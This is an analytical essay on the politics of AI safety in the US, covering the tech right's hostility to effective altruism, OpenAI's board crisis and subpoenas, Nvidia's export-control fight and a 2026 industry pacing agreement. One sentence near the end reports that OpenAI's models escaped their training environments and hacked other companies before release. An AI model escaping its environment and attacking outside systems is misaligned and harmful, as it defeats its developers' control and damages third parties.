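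Others who might know have not confirmed Andreessen's account. According to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, avoided a direct yes or no when he discussed the claim with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025. All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration* reports that Altman, whose company would have been one of the few to benefit, denied having heard of any such plan. Altman had an obvious reason to deny it, and Buchanan's evasion could mean several things.

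A podcast that Andreessen and Horowitz recorded in July 2024, two months after the meetings, suggests how a misunderstanding could have arisen. A passage that Techdirt reproduces contrasts Trump with a White House that thinks it knows "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". That is a forecast about costs, and many people in the industry shared it. When Andreessen later spoke to Rogan, he said the officials had announced what they would permit. He may simply have been telling the fuller story. But his June 2023 essay had predicted a government-protected cartel, so he went into the meetings ready to hear an official describe one.

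The administration's public conduct does not fit the plan Andreessen described. In July 2024 its telecommunications agency advised against restricting open-weight models, which are the most obvious threat to a cartel of two or three companies. Still, Andreessen's fear could be real even if he was wrong about the plan. An investor in startups had good reason to be alarmed if a senior official told him that startups would not matter.

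It is harder to say how much the meetings moved investors toward Trump. Andreessen had endorsed Democratic presidential candidates from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016. In 2024 he gave at least $4.5 million to super PACs supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He and Horowitz gave AI, taxes and cryptocurrency as their three main reasons for choosing Trump (Fortune, 2024). Their firm had billions of dollars in crypto funds, and Biden had proposed taxing the unrealised gains of very rich people, so both might well have chosen Trump even without concerns about AI. Sacks endorsed Trump in June 2024, citing the economy, the war in Ukraine, the border and the prosecutions of Trump.

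Techdirt argues that the investors wanted access and power all along, and points out that Trump later adopted AI controls too. Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) reported that by May 2026 his administration was considering measures much like Biden's. If Biden's rules alone had turned these investors against him, one would expect them to turn on Trump as well. They might reasonably answer that they trusted Trump's officials, whom they had helped choose, to use such powers sparingly.

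### Former Biden officials at Anthropic

Some of Biden's AI staff later joined Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models for the government, joined in 2025. So did Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. In March 2026, just after Trump's order against Anthropic, Sacks objected to such moves in a post that the Media Research Center (2026), a conservative campaign group, publicised.

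Anthropic did not hire most of the Biden team's senior AI staff. Pirate Wires, which is critical of that team, found that the majority had gone to universities and think tanks, and only some to industry. Companies that sell to the government usually want people who know how it works, and in early 2025 the people who had just left office were Democrats. Anthropic later hired from the Republican side as well, and in February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. By then its dispute with the Pentagon was already under way.

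The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses government records to make a more elaborate charge about Moskovitz's money. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 personnel law. Buchanan then helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged Trump to keep. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.

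Senator Ted Cruz had made the general accusation in a series of letters in 2024, claiming that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside" to suit "their own anti-competitive agenda". He named Moskovitz. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

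The links are real, but they are weak evidence of a plot. While Buchanan worked in the White House, Georgetown continued to pay his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers funded his wages. Anthropic was a few months old when he started and would not release a chatbot for another two years. The Examiner itself acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Chip controls also fit poorly with a plot against American startups, since Nvidia and its Chinese customers lose the most from them.

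In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He could no longer profit personally, but the charity would have more to give away if Anthropic prospered, so critics could still allege a conflict.

### Party loyalties

The survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left is weaker evidence about the politics of AI safety than it appears. Its respondents were volunteers, and many live outside the United States, where being on the left does not mean supporting the Democratic Party. The 70% combines people who chose "left" with those who chose "centre left". The survey also includes people who give to malaria charities and have never tried to influence an AI bill. Still, no plausible correction would make the group mostly Republican, and right-wing respondents have been rare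 in every edition.

Donation records show a clearer partisan pattern among the movement's richest supporters. Moskovitz pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump and gave heavily to Democrats in later elections. The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, claimed in a 2026 report that 99.8% of the candidates funded by a network around Coefficient Giving were Democrats. The *New York Post* ran that figure beside a total of $611 million. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the newspaper's account deceptive. The percentage covers only candidates, but the $611 million also includes gifts to political groups and safety nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that Democrats had received nearly all of the money.

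A Trump official may hardly care whether the money went to candidates or research, because Moskovitz had tried to keep Trump out of office and was also paying for much of the work on AI risk. Some people inside the movement complained that policy groups avoided working with the right for fear of losing Open Philanthropy's grants, while others replied that Horizon's Republican placements showed the opposite. But a Democratic past was clearly forgivable, since Andreessen, Musk and Trump himself all had one.

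### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Bankman-Fried was the movement's other major donor for about a year. MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student, and encouraged him to "earn to give", meaning to take a well-paid job and donate most of the income. Bankman-Fried later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became a billionaire before he was thirty. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser, to pay for work on the long-term future. The fund had committed about $160 million by that September. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from FTX, and Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic.

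FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and about $8 billion was missing. Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend it. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

He had also been one of the largest donors in American politics. Prosecutors said he gave more than $100 million in stolen customer funds to campaigns in both parties, though he gave to Democrats openly and hid much of what he gave to Republicans. His main political cause was preventing pandemics. A super PAC he funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running in a 2022 Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. Flynn lost badly, and many local voters resented the amount of outside money.

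The collapse also hurt the movement's reputation, because a movement that prided itself on careful reasoning about risk had misjudged its biggest new donor. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried, testified that he considered himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted that view. Critics could therefore argue that his philosophy had led him to steal. MacAskill and other leaders condemned him at once, and they had written before the collapse that people should not do serious harm for a greater good. But *Time* reported in March 2023 that some of those leaders had heard warnings about his conduct years earlier.

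Professional investors also misjudged Bankman-Fried. Sequoia Capital, one of the most respected firms in Silicon Valley, wrote off about $214 million it had invested in FTX. Few people took this loss as proof that venture capital is a dangerous ideology. One difference is that Sequoia had claimed only to be good at picking companies, whereas effective altruists had presented Bankman-Fried as an example of how to live.

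The fraud is a poor explanation for the timing of the attacks. The safety movement had its most successful year straight after FTX collapsed, with Biden's order and the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Politicians who were disgusted by Bankman-Fried were still listening to safety advocates in 2023. The scandal seems to have mattered later, when people who already disliked the movement could use it to turn others who had never heard of the movement against it. The 2026 White House memo, for example, mentions Bankman-Fried. FTX's collapse also left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which made it easier to describe as one billionaire's project.

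### Leicht's warnings about opportunism

Leicht criticised the safety movement's political strategy months before he wrote about the tech right. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, safety groups saw a chance to make lasting policy and rushed to use it. Leicht (2024) judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that this chance was too small for their ambitions.

In February 2025, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that AI safety advocates had succeeded in 2023 because few politicians understood AI. Politicians welcomed experts who could explain it, and the experts offered their policy ideas along with the explanation. By 2025, politicians thought they understood the subject, and their aides could find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Republicans had also come to see AI safety as a Biden-era form of technology regulation, much as Krishnan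 did when he called the movement an ally of the left.

Leicht then looked for reasons a politician might prioritize AI safety. Voters told pollsters that they supported regulation, but AI safety did not appear among the issues they cared about most. Quiet agreement between the parties works best for policies that carry little political risk, and safety rules had become risky. The remaining possibility was support from one party, but he thought the movement had ended up with "the worst of both worlds". Republicans punished it for its ties to Democrats, yet Democrats had not campaigned on AI safety and barely objected when Vice President JD Vance disowned the idea at a summit in Paris that month.

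By May many groups were trying to sound Republican. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht described organisations that had tailored their message to the Biden administration, or already leaned left, and now filled their proposals with talk of beating China. Some called a project "America First" merely because it was in the United States. He thought Republican officials could easily see through this. A group that had passed for a neutral, if slightly annoying, expert would now look like a political operator with no allies. It could also lose the trust of Democrats, who might be back in power within a few years. Other groups really were closer to the Republicans, he added, but nobody believed them now because they had hidden it under Biden.

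He gave few examples and named no offenders, so his account is hard to check. It fits well with the suspicion Humans First faced a year later, but Trump loyalists signed that group's letter, so an awkward convert could still find allies.

In the movement's defence, anyone who wanted federal rules before 2025 had to persuade the people who could make them. Biden was president, and Democrats controlled the Senate and the government of California. A safety group that refused to work with them would have waited two years for an administration that turned out to be hostile. Advocates also approached conservatives where conservatives held power. Leicht's own best example of an early success is Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and hosted the Bletchley summit.

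That defence is a better justification for working with Biden than for relying on him. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives from January 2023, and the Republican senators Hawley, Rounds and Young were interested in AI, so advocates could have looked harder for a modest bill with sponsors from both parties. Congress passes few such bills, and this one might easily have failed, but some Republicans would at least have been on record in favour of AI safety when Biden left office.

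Many other companies had also worked with Biden. In July 2023 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined Anthropic at the White House in promising to test their models for dangerous abilities. Most of their leaders quickly reconciled with Trump after he won. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave $1 million to the inauguration fund, and on Trump's second day in office he joined him to announce a $500 billion data centre project.

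## Rivalries inside the AI industry

While Altman was announcing data centres beside Trump, Anthropic, which his former colleagues had founded, was becoming the AI company the administration liked least. Leicht thought a "hard-to-parse intra-Silicon-Valley dispute" partly explained the hostility toward safety advocates, but he did not say which one. He could have meant any of several disputes, which involve different people. A quarrel between two companies does not by itself explain attacks on a movement, so each account also has to explain how safety advocates were drawn in.

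### How Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

The oldest quarrel began in a shared house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco. Dario and Daniela Amodei lived there in 2016 with Daniela's fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy. A *Wall Street Journal* account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima, describes a debate there between Dario, Karnofsky and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Brockman thought AI developers should tell all Americans what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to publicize the boldest forecasts, and Dario preferred to tell the government first. Brockman later saw this disagreement as a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, although by then Dario was warning the public more loudly than almost anyone.

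Dario joined OpenAI that summer. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people, to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Dario considered the idea close to treason and thought about quitting.

Much of what followed was ordinary office politics. Dario and Daniela kept Brockman off the language model project. Dario was angry that nobody had told him about a meeting with Barack Obama, and felt Altman played down his work. Altman once accused the siblings of plotting against him, named another executive as his source, and then denied having said so when Daniela called that executive into the room. By late 2020 Dario would stay only if he reported directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman. He left with his sister and nearly a dozen other employees. In a farewell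 memo he divided AI companies into "market" companies, which sell products, and "public-good" companies, which study the technology's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

Safety was one of several reasons for the split, but it became Anthropic's brand. Hagey and Jin report that inside the company, staff call Anthropic the "healthy alternative" and Dario Amodei has likened its rivals to tobacco companies. Competitors would lose customers and recruits if they accepted that comparison, so they have a commercial reason to argue that the danger is exaggerated or that Anthropic's concern is marketing. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic mocked chatbot advertising during the 2026 Super Bowl, Brockman wrote of "a fundamental difference in our respective outlooks on AI". By then, a dispute that had been partly about credit and job titles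 had become one about how much to fear the technology.

The split also gave later critics a family connection to point to, since Karnofsky married Daniela and sat on OpenAI's board. But neither Altman nor Brockman led the attacks on effective altruism in 2025 and 2026. Their feud with the Amodeis can explain why OpenAI would not defend Anthropic, but it does much less to explain the attacks by Sacks, who had never worked at either company.

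### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board agreed to take him back within five days.

The board that fired Altman was smaller than it had been a year earlier. Reid Hoffman had left in March, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. The remaining members were three OpenAI employees (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders. Sutskever voted Altman out along with the outsiders: Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded; Tasha McCauley, a scientist at RAND; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

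Much more is now known about the reasons for Altman's removal from OpenAI, because Musk's lawsuit against the company put several of the people involved under oath. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, and he had earlier said that the resulting document was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also accused Altman of setting executives against one another. Toner said there was "no single cause" but a pattern that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) adds that Sutskever came to regret his part in the removal and signed the letter asking for Altman's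 return to save the company.

The law firm WilmerHale had investigated the dismissal for a committee of OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found a loss of trust and concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their rights, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI wrote the summary itself and did not release the full report, so outsiders cannot verify all of it. Still, the summary agrees with the testimony of Toner and Sutskever, who had no reason to help Altman.

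Effective altruism's role in this is harder to establish. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) counted three of the six directors as having deep ties to the movement. That description fits Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley, who sat on the board of a leading EA organisation, but it exaggerates the ties of D'Angelo, who had mainly worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. D'Angelo also kept his seat after Altman returned, which suggests that Altman's side did not consider him part of an EA coup. Two months before the crisis, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists.

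Two other facts made an EA plot look more plausible. Weeks before the firing, Toner had co-written a paper that compared Anthropic's caution favourably with OpenAI's hurry to release ChatGPT, and Altman had complained to her about it. After firing Altman, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic, which Sutskever described in a deposition. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" and that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies. The talks soon ended without a deal. An investor who heard the story later could easily think that one group of friends had tried to hand OpenAI to another, though the directors may simply have wanted to find a competent chief executive quickly.

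Investors had good reason to be alarmed. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, whose directors could remove its leader without telling Microsoft first. The firing also threatened the savings of OpenAI's staff, who were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. In *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to back OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication. He thought they might have delayed free doctors and nearly free tutors for everyone. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, discussed the affair alongside Bankman-Fried's fall a year earlier. Even Tallinn, one of the movement's donors, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes".

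Of all the industry's quarrels, this one most directly turned a dispute between individuals into dislike of a movement. Investors learned that directors who held no shares and answered to a mission rather than to shareholders could destroy most of a company's value over a weekend. Investors who drew that lesson would be wary of anyone with ties to EA on any company's board, whether or not EA had actually influenced these directors.

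But the crisis did not create the tech right's hostility. Andreessen had already called AI risk a cult in June 2023, five months before the firing. And Khosla, the investor who was angriest about EA in 2023, did not join the campaign of 2025. He had supported Kamala Harris against Trump, and he disagreed with the campaign's leaders about open-weight models, one of their main causes. He wanted tighter control of such models, and in March 2024 he asked Andreessen on X whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project.

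### OpenAI's subpoenas

Musk, who provided most of OpenAI's early money, sued the company and Altman in 2024, accusing them of betraying its founding purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, he presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control the company and profit from it, and had suggested that control might pass to his children when he died.

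In 2025 OpenAI used this lawsuit to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. It subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, the youth organisation that had co-sponsored SB 1047. Calvin had previously explained that bill's amendments for the Center for AI Safety's political arm. He made the subpoena public on 10 October and wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted, among other things, his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

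NBC News found that at least seven nonprofits had received such subpoenas. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. He also said the subpoena had made it hard for his group to buy insurance. Both men denied that Musk funded their organisations.

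Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that the company wanted to know who was paying for the criticism and whether anyone was coordinating it. That was a reasonable question about some of the recipients, such as the Future of Life Institute, which had received $10 million from Musk in 2015. But OpenAI didn't need a list of a critic's press contacts to find out whether Musk had funded that critic, and messages about SB 53 had little to do with his lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

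OpenAI treated its critics as possible agents of a rival billionaire. A month later, Sacks similarly attributed public distrust of AI to donors' money. But the two campaigns had different targets. OpenAI subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity, and Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporations of all kinds. Neither belongs to the AI safety movement. OpenAI also asked about contacts with Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, had urged California to stop the restructuring. The recipients all stood in the way of a very valuable corporate reorganisation. Safety groups were prominent among them, and the subpoenas probably took up a good deal of their time, but OpenAI was not pursuing anyone over their moral views.

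### Former colleagues from PayPal

Four days after Calvin's post, Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and two of his former PayPal colleagues, Hoffman and Musk, took sides. All three had worked there around 2000, as had Thiel. According to Nolan, Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in it. He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and complained that some other laboratories clearly disregarded safety and made "bots that sometimes go full-fascist". He did not name Musk's company, xAI, but its chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler that July.

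Sacks replied by calling Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", without addressing AI, and Musk endorsed the reply in one word. The insult had some basis, because Hoffman is a large Democratic donor who had helped pay for the writer E. Jean Carroll's lawsuit against Trump. But it had no bearing on whether Anthropic's models were safe or its lobbying was honest.

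This exchange shows how AI safety could get drawn into a party quarrel. If readers knew only that Trump's adviser had attacked Anthropic and that one of Trump's best-known enemies had defended it, they would assume that caution about AI was a Democratic position. Amodei saw this danger, and in his statement a week later he quoted Vice President Vance with approval. Hoffman was an unlikely defender of the safety movement. Supporters of SB 1047 had counted him among the donors who opposed it, and in 2022, while still on OpenAI's board, he had co-founded his own AI company, Inflection AI. He was defending Anthropic, in which he had invested, and some of its competitors against a political opponent.

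Old friendships are a poor guide to what came next. In September 2026 Musk reposted Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right".

### Startups, open-weight models and Sacks's portfolio

The feuds among founders involve perhaps twenty people. Many more people have commercial interests at stake, which can lead an investor to oppose safety advocates he has never met.

Most startups that a venture firm backs buy access to another company's model and build a product on it rather than training a frontier model themselves. Suppose a startup spends $40 of every $100 it earns on this access. If free open-weight models halve the price, the startup keeps another $20 and the laboratory that sold the access loses $20. An investor with fifty such startups therefore wants many competing models and as few limits on releasing them as possible, and a rule that discourages open releases could hurt the whole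 portfolio. Safety advocates, who have proposed such rules since 2023, are a commercial threat to this investor in a way that they are not to OpenAI, which sells the access.

Andreessen Horowitz had some financial reason to defend open-weight models. It led early funding rounds for Mistral, a French developer of such models, and for Thinking Machines, and it also backed Cursor. In July 2026, Sacks named Thinking Machines and Cursor as startups that Anthropic's position on Chinese models would damage. However, Andreessen Horowitz also bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, which compete with open-weight models, so its holdings could explain almost any opinion it took on open models. They better explain its general dislike of costly rules, since nearly every company it has invested in would have to pay to comply.

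Sacks's investments became a public issue because he made policy while keeping many of them. He worked for Trump as a special government employee, a part-time status that let him stay at Craft Ventures. In 2025, White House lawyers gave him written waivers from the conflict-of-interest rules, one for cryptocurrency and another for AI. In the waivers, they wrote that he had sold or was selling most of the assets that raised concerns, including his shares in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and that the remainder was too small to affect his judgement.

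In November 2025 the *New York Times* analysed his disclosures and counted 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI that his policies might help. The filings listed hundreds of these as software or hardware companies, although the companies advertised themselves as AI businesses. The newspaper also noted that the filings did not give the value of his remaining investments or the dates he sold the others.

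Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and had a law firm write to the newspaper. His spokeswoman said the claim of a conflict was false, that he had followed the rules for special government employees, and that ethics officials had told him to sell stakes in certain types of AI company but not others. She added that government service had cost him money. That may well be true, because he gave up large positions in xAI and cryptocurrency before he could know what they would be worth.

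The figure of 449 also sounds more damning than it is. By 2025 nearly every software company claimed some connection to AI, so any technology investor would have had a similar list. Sacks did stand to benefit from light regulation of AI across hundreds of companies. His investments also gave him good reason to see AI policy from a startup's position, though he would have done so anyway after more than twenty years of founding and funding startups. None of this shows that he acted for money. Proving corruption would require a decision that helped his companies and that he would not otherwise have supported, and nobody has identified one concerning AI safety.

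### Nvidia and the export controls

Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, and its interest is simpler than that of the venture firms. Export controls stop it from selling its best products in China. When the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for that market, the company wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter. The administration lifted the restriction in July 2025 after Jensen Huang lobbied against it.

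Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports. In April 2025 it wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bellies and packed them alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales". In June Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI. He accused Amodei of believing the technology was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that accusation a lie.

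By September, Nvidia was attacking an outlook as well as a competitor. It compared the GAIN AI Act, Senator Banks's bill on chip sales that was then before Congress, to a Biden-era export rule, which it called "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction". The word "doomer" now covered all supporters of export controls, including many who are concerned about the Chinese army and have never worried about rogue AI. The label was partly accurate, because people from CSET and the Horizon fellowships had worked on the controls.

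Nvidia's opposition matters more than a venture firm's because Huang has access to the president. Leicht wrote in October 2025 that the company's influence extended well beyond technology officials and "deep into the Oval Office", because so much of the stock market depended on Nvidia. A year later, AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) described Huang and Sacks as the president's advisers on AI.

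Nvidia and Anthropic also have commercial interests in common. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which needs enormous numbers of chips. Huang could profit from Anthropic's growth while working against its ideas about China, and he had good reason to want Amodei to stop frightening people.

### When the laboratory leaders agreed

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the rival laboratories took the same side on pacing AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reconstructed the day in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published his essay on the subject at 10 a.m. Washington time, and Musk endorsed it an hour later. At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct.

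The AI leaders had not agreed on much detail. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI had already called for mandatory national safety requirements that week. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Musk had suggested that competitors test each other's models for a week or two before release, because he doubted that officials could judge them. Altman stressed that progress would still be rapid, but said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

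The hostility continued after the laboratories agreed, which suggests that feuds between them had not driven it. Trump called the danger a hoax two days after they agreed, and the campaign against effective altruism followed within two weeks. The attacks in those weeks came from the president, his advisers and the Pentagon, while the competitors who had most to gain from hurting Anthropic were supporting the company.

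The critics also singled out Amodei among the four leaders, even when the others agreed with him. Curi and Caputo report that people around Trump considered him the chief spokesman for AI safety because of his earlier fallouts with the administration, above all the Pentagon dispute. Musk, who had spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump, could say "Dario is right" without anyone circulating a memo about his philosophy. Rivalry may have contributed indirectly, since Altman had made peace with Trump and taken the Pentagon contract that Anthropic would not sign.

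Opposition to a coordinated slowdown came from laboratories as well as investors. Sacks led the reaction. On the same Saturday he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Zuckerberg, who runs one of the largest AI laboratories in the world, also opposed a coordinated slowdown. He argued that people will not use AI agents that disobey them, so every laboratory already has a reason to make its models safe. He said Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security without asking anyone else to wait (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Investors also had stakes in the laboratories, since Greylock had money in Anthropic and Nvidia had money in nearly all of them.

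Zuckerberg's argument does not cover models that are still inside the laboratory. Customers will notice when an agent ignores instructions and will stop paying for it, but they have no way to notice that a model is unsafe before its release. That summer, OpenAI's models had escaped their training environments and hacked other companies before they were released. Liability might discourage some of this, but only for harms small enough that the company could survive paying for them.

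Commercial interest could explain his position, but it could also have explained the opposite one. Meta was behind the leaders, so it might have welcomed anything that slowed them down, or resisted a pact that would freeze their lead. Huang's commercial interest is clearer, because laboratories that train fewer models need fewer chips. Yet he was milder than Trump. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, reports that Huang dismissed predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science" but praised Coxon's "great courage", and said companies should pause if they felt their work was out of control.

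Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang could all accept a company choosing to slow down, but they opposed companies slowing down together under government-enforced rules. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, fell somewhere in between. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the outside evaluators, but did not want "a handful of entities" to control the process. The people involved divided more clearly over the role of government than by type of company. Musk and Hassabis were closer to their opponents than that Saturday's headlines suggested, since neither had asked for a powerful regulator.

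It also fits the industry's agreement at the White House on 29 September. Zuckerberg drafted a statement of principles on AI safety, Huang helped win the laboratories' support for it, and Trump praised self-regulation. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relays an account from people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. They said that just after the executives had agreed to sign, Huang and others at the lunch questioned Amodei about his public warnings. Amodei answered that it was important to be honest. The executives then went outside and appeared with the president for the cameras.

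## The argument that safety advocates were a politically safe target

Leicht cited industry feuds as one cause of the hostility but thought people underrated a simpler one, that "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators".

### Leicht's reasoning

Leicht starts from what each group brings to the Republican coalition. The Christian right and the populists who campaign on jobs both bring voters in states the party needs. Members of Congress know this, and party leaders can defend a concession to either group as good electoral sense. The tech right has no such voters to offer. Software engineers are few, most of them live around San Francisco, and their votes will not win California for a Republican.

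A group like that can still get a lot from a president, as long as nobody else in the coalition minds. Leicht's example is cryptocurrency, which matters a lot to people who own it and hardly at all to anyone else. The tech right's opponents on chip exports were national security specialists who had already fallen out of favour with the administration. Building data centres suited an administration that liked deregulation and business deals.

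The tech right's position gets worse when voters start to care about an issue, because it then has to fight or bargain with people who have more power in the party. Leicht infers that its members choose their fights carefully and look for enemies outside the coalition. No Republican in Congress would take an insult to effective altruists personally, but if Sacks dismissed worries about jobs and mental health as flatly as he dismissed worries about frontier models, powerful Republican lawmakers would begin to ask why tech investors were so close to the president.

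The expected cost of an attack depends on how likely somebody is to hit back and how much damage they could do. On Leicht's reasoning, the costs in October 2025 looked roughly like this:

| Whom the tech right might attack | Republicans likely to object | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists and AI safety advocates | Almost none | Low |
| People worried about jobs | Populist senators and activists such as Hawley and Bannon | High, and rising if AI causes layoffs |
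| Parents and child-safety campaigners | Religious conservatives, state attorneys general, many members of Congress | High |
| Defenders of state AI laws | Republican governors and state legislators | High |

The tech right also had something to gain from attacking safety advocates. It needed to explain why so many Americans disliked AI and why states kept passing laws about it, and an enemy outside the party let it do this without blaming Republicans. Low political risk alone does not explain the attacks, since keeping quiet would have been even safer.

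Sacks's 2025 claim that effective altruist billionaires were exaggerating job losses is good evidence for Leicht's view. At the time, Bannon was predicting that AI would wipe out entry-level jobs, and he had a large audience among Trump's most loyal supporters. Sacks was evidently willing to dismiss a worry that many Republicans shared, but he blamed it on people outside the party.

Attacks on safety advocates could come to look much like a strategy within a few months, even if nobody planned them. An official who mocks worried parents will hear from angry senators and probably won't do it again, while one who mocks effective altruists gets applause on X, which encourages the habit.

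### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

Leicht's main example is the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House by one vote in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia and a prominent Trump supporter, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in the bill and would have voted against it. Her opposition alone could have defeated the bill.

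Republicans in the states objected too. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* describes a press conference at which eight of them criticised the moratorium. Heidi Balderree, a state senator from Utah, argued that the founders had created the states as "learning laboratories" and called federal interference "a constitutional issue". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit concerned with AI's harms and emerging risks, hosted the event, so advocates of AI regulation could already find Republican allies on states' rights. In late June, 17 Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

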